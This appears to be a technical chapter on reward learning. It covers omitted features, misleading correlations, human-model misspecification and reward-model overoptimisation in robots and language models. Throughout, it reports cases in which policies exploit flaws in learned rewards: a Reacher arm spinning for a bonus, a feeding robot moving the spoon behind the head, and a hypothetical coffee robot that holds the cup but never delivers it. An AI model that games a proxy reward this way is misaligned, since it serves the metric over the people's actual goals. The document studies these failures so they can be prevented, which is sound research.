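A simulation from a software package for estimating rewards, econirl's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026), measures what an omitted interaction can cost. The environment has 24 states and three actions, with a discount factor of 0.95. One action always earns zero. The true reward for the other two is

1.0f₁ − 0.8f₂ + 2.5f₁f₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are features of the state and action. Simulated decision-makers choose according to the maximum-entropy model and produce 15,000 observations. The developers repeated the test three times with new data from the same environment. Every method that fits a linear reward receives f₁ and f₂ but not their product.

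| Method | Reward it fits | Distance from true choice probabilities | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Linear | 0.105 | 0.97 |
| Maximum entropy | Neural network | 0.022 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | Neural network | 0.022 | 0.04 |
| GLADIUS | Neural network, converted to linear | 0.038 | 1.16 |
| Copying the choices | None | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to make the two sets of choices match, so a distance of about 0.10 means that the linear model misplaces roughly a tenth of the probability. Welfare lost is the regret of the resulting policy. Most of the other linear methods gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the shared reward class matters more than the fitting procedure. Compared with its neural counterpart, the linear maximum-entropy method is about five times as far from the true choices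 but loses about 25 times as much welfare. Designers who judged it only by how well it predicts choices would underestimate the welfare loss.

The GLADIUS result suggests that the linear form is the cause. GLADIUS learns the behaviour with a neural network and matches the choices fairly well, but then converts what it has learned into a linear reward, which loses more welfare than the rewards from most of the linear methods.

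In this environment, the neural methods' low losses show only that they matched the behaviour, because copying the choices without estimating any reward gives slightly lower losses.

A changed environment would be a better test, and econirl's *Simulation Studies* describes three kinds of change: shifting a payoff, altering the dynamics and penalising an action. But the benchmark computes a new policy only for linear rewards. It keeps the neural methods' old policies, which lose about 70 points when an action is penalised. The true decision-maker's old policy would lose about as much, so the loss doesn't show whether the neural rewards would transfer.

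The size of the gap also depends on the simulation's design. The developers used a single environment and deliberately made the interaction stronger than either feature's own effect, so that the error from leaving it out would be visible. A weaker interaction would narrow the gap, and with no interaction the linear model would be correct. Adding the product f₁f₂ as a third feature would also make the linear model correct, though the simulation didn't include this option. Designers who suspect a particular interaction can therefore add it to a linear model instead of switching to a neural network.

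### A feeding robot that cannot see the food

A neural network is also too simple if its inputs leave out something that matters. Tien and colleagues tested this with their simulated feeding robot. The reward model's inputs at first included how much food had reached the patient's mouth, how much had fallen on the floor and how much had hit the patient. A policy trained on that reward model succeeded 97% of the time. Without these inputs, the success rate fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth, but it spilled the food.

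The network had put too much weight on the inputs it still had. It relied more heavily on part of the distance between spoon and mouth, and also gave weight to a joint angle and two components of the arm's movement, none of which affects the true reward. This is the same kind of error as the weight of 1.8 on smoothness, although here a neural network produced it.

A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in feeding someone 99% of the time, even though the robot couldn't see the food. But the reward model needed that information to tell a full spoon from an empty one when scoring the robot's attempts. Designers who leave out a sensor because the robot can work without it may therefore remove something the reward model needs. The sensor could stay in the training laboratory, since the reward model isn't used after training.

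The missing information also increased policy drift. A symmetric version of the KL divergence between the reward model's training data and the final policy's behaviour rose from 4.7 to 45.7. Unlike most of the failures in the paper, this failure was already visible on the training data. The reward model without food information had an EPIC distance of 0.68 from the true reward, compared with 0.17 for the model with full information. EPIC scores the disagreement between two reward functions from 0 to 1. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had written the true reward themselves.

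### Noticing that a feature is missing

A robot that doesn't know the true reward can still look for signs of a missing feature in how people behave. Haug and colleagues proved that when the teaching risk is above zero and a technical smoothness condition holds, behaviour that is optimal under the true reward looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. A person who seems irrational may therefore be pursuing something the robot doesn't measure.

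*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm while it works. In one example, the person pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot tracks its distance from the table but not from people. The push also changes the distance from the table, so an ordinary learning rule changes the learned reward to favor a lower arm position.

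Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend the method to demonstrations and explain it in more detail. It assumes that people don't push harder than they need to. For each correction, the robot takes these steps:

1. It measures the push u and calculates how the push changes the features it knows.
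2. It finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It estimates how rational the push was, given those features:

   β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

   where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people mind the effort.
4. It converts β̂ into a probability that the known features explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
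5. It updates its weights in proportion to that probability.

Suppose pushes have two dimensions, λ is 1 and only downward force changes the distance from the table. A person pushes with a force of 1 downwards and 3 sideways. This push has a squared size of 10, but a downward push with a squared size of 1 would have changed the table distance just as much. The difference is 9, so the estimate is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. An estimate this low means the person probably wanted something else, so the robot barely changes its weights. If the sideways force had been only 0.5, the estimate would have been 4 and the robot would have learned from the push almost as usual.

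To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup it was carrying. They then calculated β̂ with and without the corrected feature in the robot's model, and it was significantly higher with the feature. Without it, the pushes still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that people didn't intend to teach it.

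In a separate study, 12 participants pushed a robot to correct it while it learned from their pushes. When the corrections concerned a feature missing from the model, a robot that estimated the person's rationality had significantly lower regret than one that treated every push as reliable. When the model contained the feature, the two performed about equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated rationality, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected because a robot that ignores a correction it misunderstands avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person meant.

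To learn from demonstrations, the robot calculates the probability of many combinations of feature weights and levels of rationality. Bobu and colleagues gave it three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the demonstrations. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot didn't measure, its confidence was low for every combination of weights.

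The method struggled when people started their demonstrations from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body then also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people had taken paths that ignored the laptop. The detector is least reliable when the fitted weights are most misleading, because omitted-variable bias is also strongest when a known feature is closely correlated with the missing one and can explain the person's behaviour.

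Low confidence can also be a false alarm, when the right feature is already in the model. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature rewarded lowering it to table height immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked like poor evidence for any set of weights, though the robot identified the correct weights from all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't tell from low confidence whether a feature is missing or its assumption about how people behave is wrong.

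The signal also weakens as the reward class grows. Suppose the robot in the pushing example also measures its distance from the laptop, which changes when it moves sideways. If the robot has to explain both changes at once, only the person's actual push produces them. The difference in the formula is then zero, and the push looks perfectly rational whatever the person had in mind. Bobu and colleagues calculate a separate estimate for each feature, because people often change several by accident, but in a large class some reward will still explain almost any single correction or demonstration. With a neural network, it may take many varied examples to rule out every wrong reward. The experiments used only a few features, so they don't show how well the method would work with a neural reward.

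Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the missing feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes two ways for people to supply that information. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a person guides the robot from situations where the new feature is strong to ones where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a safe distance away. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along each of these paths, and the robot adds that quantity to its features. In the other method, the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the change.

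Demonstrations sometimes give too little information about features already on the robot's feature list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) identifies these features by how much they vary between demonstrations. A feature that people consistently care about varies little, while a neglected one varies widely. The robot says in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

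## What a flexible reward model gets wrong

A neural network with the right inputs can represent rewards that a linear model cannot, such as a penalty for nearness that applies only at high speed. It can also represent a vast number of wrong rewards that match the right one on almost every recorded trip. Fitting may produce any of these, and the error stays hidden until a policy reaches situations where the wrong reward differs from the right one.

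### High accuracy and failed tasks

Tien and colleagues looked for this failure in conditions that should have favoured the network. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (a standard test called Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They trained an expert policy on each task's true reward, then produced attempts of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. In each pair of attempts, they labelled the one with the higher true reward as better, so the labels contained no mistakes.

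Their largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairwise comparisons of 324 attempts. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and its inputs contained everything the true reward depended on. They tested it on 1,770 comparisons between new attempts, then trained a policy on it for a million steps.

| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
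|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The 60% for feeding is well below the 97% that a fully informed reward model reached in the hidden-food experiment, so the feeding result depends heavily on the set-up or on chance. The other two tasks failed almost completely.

The failures came from the learned reward rather than from poor policy training. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than the successful policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the failed policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward and the successful policy scored 3.4, but their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6 respectively.

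The accuracy figures look reassuring because the test attempts came from the same source as the training attempts. In such data, attempts with more random actions usually earn less reward, so any feature that varies with the amount of randomness helps predict the winner, whether or not it matters for the task.

More data of the same kind helped unevenly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. More data did fix the reward in a fourth environment, HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The reward learned from 780 comparisons ranked the poor policy trained on it above the expert, but the one learned from 52,326 ranked the expert far higher, so the remaining poor performance came from policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute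 this fix to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### A misread feature and several irrelevant ones

The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head because its reward model had learned the wrong rule for the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, which is negative while the spoon is in front. The model had learned "higher is better" instead of "closer to zero is better". Under both rules, a spoon at −2 centimetres scores better than one at −10. A spoon at +10, behind the mouth, scores better than either under the first rule but worse than the one at −2 under the second, and few recordings, if any, showed a spoon there.

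The network learned something close to "higher is better". Its reward rose at a nearly constant rate as the difference increased, when it should have started to fall once the difference passed zero. The network had ample capacity for the right rule, since two of its units can represent an absolute value, but the recordings contained almost no evidence about which rule was right.

Reacher failed because of *distractors*, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. Eight of the reward model's 13 inputs were distractors, and two of these were the speeds of the arm's joints. Fast turning was slightly more common in the high-reward states of the training data, so the reward model gave it a small bonus. The policy then learned to fold the arm and spin it much faster than in any recording. The reward model had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below successful ones, but at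 these speeds the bonus for turning outweighed everything else.

The coffee robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its reward model gives 0.01 points each time the robot turns on the spot. If the recorded trips contain at most ten turns each, the bonus never exceeds 0.1 points and rarely changes which trip wins a comparison. But a robot that turns a thousand times collects 10 points, enough to offset the penalty for two spills.

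Removing the distractors from Reacher improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues put more of them back. In itch scratching, removing them cut the measured policy drift from 18.7 to 8.6. It didn't help in feeding, because the network was misusing an input that the true reward depends on. Designers should therefore leave out inputs they know are irrelevant, but doing so won't correct the network's misuse of a relevant one.

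When simulated people chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Reward models trained on these labels ranked test comparisons at least as well as those trained on perfect labels, but they produced far worse policies. Across the experiments with imperfect labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

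### More capacity or one more feature

Tien and colleagues also trained a larger network, with three hidden layers of 256 units and more than ten times as many parameters. They measured each network's EPIC distance from the true reward in two sets of situations.

| Situations compared | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the reward model's training data | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| Those met during policy training | 0.598 | 0.707 |

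The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training data but considerably further from it during policy training, where the gap between the two networks was almost five times as large. A designer with access only to the training data would have picked the larger network, even though accuracy during policy training matters more.

This is only one pair of networks, and the effect of capacity on the trained policies was less uniform. Extra capacity steadily improved the policy only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the same number of comparisons, performance first rose with capacity and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks generally did worse because of ordinary overfitting, which tended to show up in validation accuracy. The results show that a larger network can do harm even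 with tens of thousands of comparisons, but they don't support a rule that smaller networks are safer.

In the itch-scratching task, more comparisons, a larger network, removing distractors and error-free labels all failed to produce a policy that could scratch the itch. A scratch succeeds only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact and presses no harder than a set limit. The reward model received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, including those from the previous moment.

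The researchers then added one input, "scratched", which records whether the robot has just made a successful scratch. Performance rose sharply, and policy drift fell from 15.6 to 8.6. They suspect that without this input the network relied on simple correlations that hold throughout an attempt, instead of a rule that combines many measurements and applies only at certain moments. The network's sensitivity to each input stayed roughly constant over time when it should have changed with the context, which supports this explanation.

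A person's knowledge of what counts as a scratch thus helped more than tens of thousands of extra comparisons. The improved model was still a neural network, so this doesn't show that the designers should have used a linear reward. They could combine a flexible model with a few hand-chosen features.

### Unlimited data and a wrong model of the human

Recordings that included a few attempts with the spoon behind the head, or with a spinning arm, could in principle correct the feeding and Reacher rewards, because they would show people disliking what the model rewards. But no amount of data can correct a wrong assumption about how people's choices reflect what they want.

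Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such a mistake can make an unrestricted reward model learn the wrong function exactly. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected future reward from that state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. People who compare short clips may take this future reward into account. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the reward it contains plus the value of its final state.

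Suppose two clips start in the same state, and one ends in state A and the other in state B. Under this assumption, the log-odds that a person prefers the first clip are

V(A) − V(B).

The usual fitting method assumes that people add up only the rewards in each clip. The shared starting state cancels, so it predicts log-odds of

R(A) − R(B).

If a reward model can assign any number to each state and is fit to unlimited comparisons, the difference in learned reward equals the difference in V for every pair of states that people compare. If those pairs link all the states, directly or through other pairs, the learned reward is V(s) plus a constant. The model has then learned value instead of reward, even though it predicts every choice perfectly.

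In the coffee robot example, suppose one clip ends with the robot holding a full cup and another with it empty-handed. Neither shows a delivery, and holding a cup earns no reward in itself. But a full cup makes a delivery likely, and if that raises the expected future reward by 2, staff choose the first clip 88% of the time. The fitted reward is then 2 points higher for every moment the robot holds a full cup, so the robot can collect a high reward by never handing the cup over.

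A harmless shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), avoids this problem because it adds the discounted potential Φ of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. A reward equal to the value function lacks that subtraction. Marklund and colleagues contrast their result with work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on the *advantage* of an action, which is how far its expected return falls short of the best action's. The advantage equals the true reward plus a shaping term with Φ = V, averaged over the possible next states, so a reward model that learns it exactly has the same best policies as the true reward. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, however, policies trained on approximations of the advantage did poorly.

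An experiment with Atari games suggests that the confusion of value with reward also occurs in practice. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on rewards learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the reward model had come to give high reward for progress towards the key.

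The theorem assumes single-step clips and people who judge the future perfectly. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still be harmful. In a three-state example, even a slight mixture produces the worst possible policy. A smaller reward class might not be able to represent the value function. For instance, if the coffee robot's only features were deliveries and spills, the model couldn't reward holding a cup, but it might put the wrong weights on deliveries and spills instead.

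### Why good predictions don't settle what people want

Learning from demonstrations has the same problem. In an essay republished on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if small flaws make it wrong on two days, it scores worse. Choosing the model with the more accurate predictions then gives the wrong reward. This matters when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person will take it but the chosen model predicts more boring work.

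One might object that real behaviour contains more detail than this. People study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure, and a model that understands the goal could use those differences to predict better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but note that in language modelling, simple models of word sequences have historically predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure. A more realistic explanation therefore doesn't always give better predictions, though their examples don't show how often this happens with human goals.

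They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from random mistakes. After she had waited six days, it inferred with high confidence that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. Another learner allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give too much weight to the immediate present and so keep postponing unpleasant tasks. It never reached that conclusion with confidence. Both learners were given the same behaviour, so their conclusions differed because of the kinds of irrationality each one allowed for.

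More observations might eventually separate those two explanations, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that in other cases they would not. In one example, Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking in almost any circumstances, even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts this behaviour well in every situation, but it may be false, because Bob may be addicted and want to stop. People distinguish valuing smoking from being addicted to it using what they know about addiction, which a record of Bob's choices doesn't contain.

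### Which mistakes about people are tolerable

Some errors in the model of the human do no harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which ones, assuming unlimited data. In its framework, a person with the true reward behaves according to one rule, while the learner assumes another and finds a reward that would produce the same behaviour under that assumed rule. The assumed rule is robust if every such reward meets a chosen standard. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

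They applied these standards to three common models. The optimality model assumes that people always choose a best action. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people choose action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and then acting optimally, and β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. The maximum causal entropy model, a version of the maximum-entropy approach for settings where actions have uncertain results, assumes that people trade off reward against randomness in their behaviour.

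| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann-rational model is a much safer assumption than perfect optimality. If staff usually take the best route and their mistakes follow some unknown pattern, the best policies under the learned reward are still the right ones. But the gaps in reward between the best route and the others may be wrong, which matters when training produces a policy that is good but not optimal.

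None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about how actions change the world. Suppose a person is equally likely to take a biscuit now or walk ten steps for a coffee. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the coffee must be worth 2.87 biscuits, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. A learner that uses 0.99 instead would infer a value of only 1.11. A robot trained on that reward would bring the person two biscuits rather than one coffee, although the person would prefer the coffee.

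This sensitivity is a problem because designers often choose the discount factor for convenience and can't easily find out which one a person was using. Restricting the reward class offers little protection, since Skalse and Abate show that their results largely hold for smaller classes, including linear rewards. Particular restrictions can still remove a problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

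Under Skalse and Abate's strict standards, a learned reward fails even if its best policy differs only slightly from the true reward's. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to lead to similar policies, though they don't prove it. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward, which also suggests that an approximate model can be good enough. Designers still need to check whether the model's errors are small, and they can't determine this from its predictive accuracy.

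### Teaching features one at a time

The "scratched" input suggests that a model could stay flexible but have fewer ways to go wrong if people taught it the important features first. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* builds on the method in which a person guides the robot from situations where a feature is strong to ones where it is weak.

Each guided movement, called a *feature trace*, provides many comparisons, because every earlier state should score higher than every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average in the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to states instead of whole attempts. Further pairs train it to give all traces the same high value at the start and the same low value at the end. The robot then needs only a few demonstrations or corrections to learn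 one weight per feature.

The experiments compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations using the maximum-entropy method. Experts provided the data on a real robot arm, and each demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace. The experiments measured how far each learned reward was from the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data.

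In one set of tests, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. One method learned the missing feature separately from traces, while the other trained a network on demonstrations. Both received the known features. Learning the feature separately gave a significantly more accurate reward with every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its error fell steadily as data increased. The network's error showed no such trend, and its results varied much more depending on which demonstrations it received.

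In a harder set of tests, the robot started with no features. For a reward with three features, the new method used up to ten traces per feature and three demonstrations, while its competitor used up to 30 demonstrations. The competitor matched the new method when the reward was the distance from the table, but did worse when the reward combined two or three features. The difference also appeared in the robot's movements, where it was statistically significant for the two harder tasks but not for all three tasks together.

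Twelve novices with technical backgrounds taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot needed only one of these features, its reward was still significantly better than the one learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, but this advantage was no longer reliable when novices taught every feature. The test conditions favoured the demonstrations, which came from experts using better equipment, but the result also shows that errors in several learned features can add up.

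Teaching features separately doesn't eliminate misleading correlations either, because a neural network still has to learn each feature. Even the expert traces gave poor results when the network received both the positions and the orientations of the arm, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. The method also requires a person who knows which feature is missing and can demonstrate it, which is easy for distance from a laptop but hard for something like comfort.

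### Asking for reasons

A person who can't demonstrate a feature may still be able to name it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people for a short reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and use it to decide which part of the reward model should explain the choice.

Their method, ReCouPLe, works as follows:

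1. A trainable network turns each attempt into a list of numbers, φ.
2. A language model whose parameters stay fixed turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ, both of the same length as φ. The reward of the attempt is φ·θ.
3. The program splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder at right angles to it. The part along ψ is (φ·ψ/‖ψ‖²)ψ.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the reward from the part along ψ predicts the person's choice by itself.
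5. A further penalty limits what the remainder can contribute. The strict version pushes the remainder's reward to be equal for both attempts, and the looser version only pushes its difference to be smaller than the difference along ψ.

To test the method, Hwang and colleagues built simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes or place it in a bin. During training, the larger cube was always red in the pick-up task and always blue in the bin task. They trained the reward models on a thousand comparisons per task, then swapped the colours. A model that had learned colour instead of size would now reward handling the wrong cube.

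| Method | Picking, original colours | Picking, swapped colours | Placing, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one task at a time | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, both tasks together | 95.3% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 94.0% | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 99.3% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 96.7% | 63.3% | 80.7% |

All the methods do well on the original colours. After the swap, the standard model for picking does little better than chance, and adding reasons as an extra target barely helps. The strict version of ReCouPLe makes far fewer mistakes, which suggests that the gain comes from forcing the stated reason to explain the choice, not just from the extra information.

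More comparisons helped the standard approach less than the strict version. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 57.3% to 69.3% for the standard approach and from 73.3% to 91.3% for the strict version. With 1,000 comparisons per task, reasons for only a quarter of them were enough to reach 78.3%, so people would not have to explain every choice.

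The standard model did much worse with camera images. It ranked only 16.7% of the swapped picking comparisons correctly, so it usually ranked by colour. The strict version reached 70.7% when trained on two tasks and 96.0% when trained on four. Some of that improvement came from the variety of tasks, since the standard model also rose to 53.3% with four tasks, in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue.

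Which version works better depends on how people choose. The strict version suits the cube tasks because size explains every preference. The looser version did best in another simulated test, where people's reasons varied and the misleading cue was the background colour. After the background colours changed, it scored 79.3% and 90.0% on two pushing tasks, compared with 23.3% and 11.3% for the standard model.

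Reasons would probably help less with real users than they did in these tests, which all took place in simulation. A program generated every reason from the true reward or from the known rule about cube size, so none was false or confused. People may not know why they prefer one attempt to another, or may give a reason that sounds better than the real one.

Reasons could also reinforce the confusion between reward and value. Someone who prefers the clip of the coffee robot with a full cup might honestly explain, "because it has picked up the coffee". A model that treats this as the cause of the preference would learn to reward holding the cup, although the person wants the coffee delivered. Avoiding this would require asking people what they want for its own sake, or giving the learner a model of choice that accounts for what people expect to happen next.

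## Reward model size and form in language model training

The robots' reward networks had to learn from comparisons both which features matter and how much weight to give each one. A chatbot's reward model starts from a network already trained to predict large amounts of text, so it has many of the features it needs before it is trained on comparisons. A large network is therefore less risky here than it was for the feeding robot, although policy training can still exploit its errors.

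### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model converts a prompt and the reply so far into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the *hidden state*. Its last layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next word. To make a reward model, engineers replace the last layer with a single row of weights w, which gives one score for a finished reply:

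r(prompt, reply) = w·h,

where h is the hidden state after the last word. They fit the weights to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. Usually they adjust all the network's other parameters too, as Aouad and colleagues did.

If the rest of the network stayed fixed, this would be a linear reward with thousands of features instead of the coffee robot's three. *Sparse autoencoders* make these features easier to read by rewriting the hidden state as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. *SparseRM* (2026) keeps the directions that carry information about people's preferences and adds up their strengths with a simple scoring layer. On three preference tasks, it outperformed most mainstream reward models with less than 1% of the trainable parameters, which suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of the useful features. In *Interpretable Reward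 Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) build a similar layer into the reward model itself, so designers can trace a score to particular features and adjust them when preferences change.

Reward models also inherit biases from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma language models by scoring every item in the vocabulary as an answer to the same prompts. The two groups differed systematically in the values they scored highly, and the researchers traced the differences to the original models' word probabilities. The biases reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. In the coffee example, the starting weights determined whatever the two recorded routes left open. Pretrained weights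 probably play the same role for questions that the preference comparisons don't settle.

### The 2022 experiments on size and overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the size of a reward model affects the policy trained on it. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher score as better. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, and the main policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

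They optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n sampling*, which samples n replies from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling changes no parameters, but it shifts the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This divergence is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward, R, closely followed these formulas:

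Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

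d* = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd*.

Beyond the peak, the policy's gold reward gradually falls back to its starting value. It gets there at twice the peak distance (four times the KL divergence) under best-of-n, and at e times the peak distance (about 7.4 times the divergence) under reinforcement learning.

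As the proxy reward models grew, β fell smoothly, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every size, so β alone determined the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to a divergence of 20 and the gain rises to 1.79. The policy can then reach almost three times the KL divergence before overoptimisation starts, but the largest achievable gain rises by only about a third.

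Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, on average only half of any gain in proxy reward is real. This noise slows the rise in gold reward, which lowers α, but can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This interpretation of the curves is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure the two kinds of error separately.

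Results for individual questions were much less regular than the averages. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado, and had a much higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than that of "A sponge".

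Data mattered as well as size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above this threshold, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for a single pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

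A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The formula also predicts that fitting a new reward model for each of k equal rounds of training would raise the final gain by βd log k, if α and β stay the same in every round.

The experiment measures outcomes with a gold model instead of human judgment, so its results don't include harm from errors that the gold model and the proxies share.

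### Larger reward models since 2025

Newer experiments use far larger reward models, and size still helps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot replies. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a mathematics competition, though the choice of reward model changed coding results by less than 1%. The policy trained with the 7-billion reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer replies. Reply length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion model, as one would expect if larger reward models extrapolate less from superficial features.

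*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that when reward models are pretrained to recognise whether replies come from the same policy, their validation loss on that task falls as a power law in the number of parameters. Larger models are therefore predictably better at telling policies apart, but the loss doesn't measure how well they fit human preferences or how much they improve a policy trained with them.

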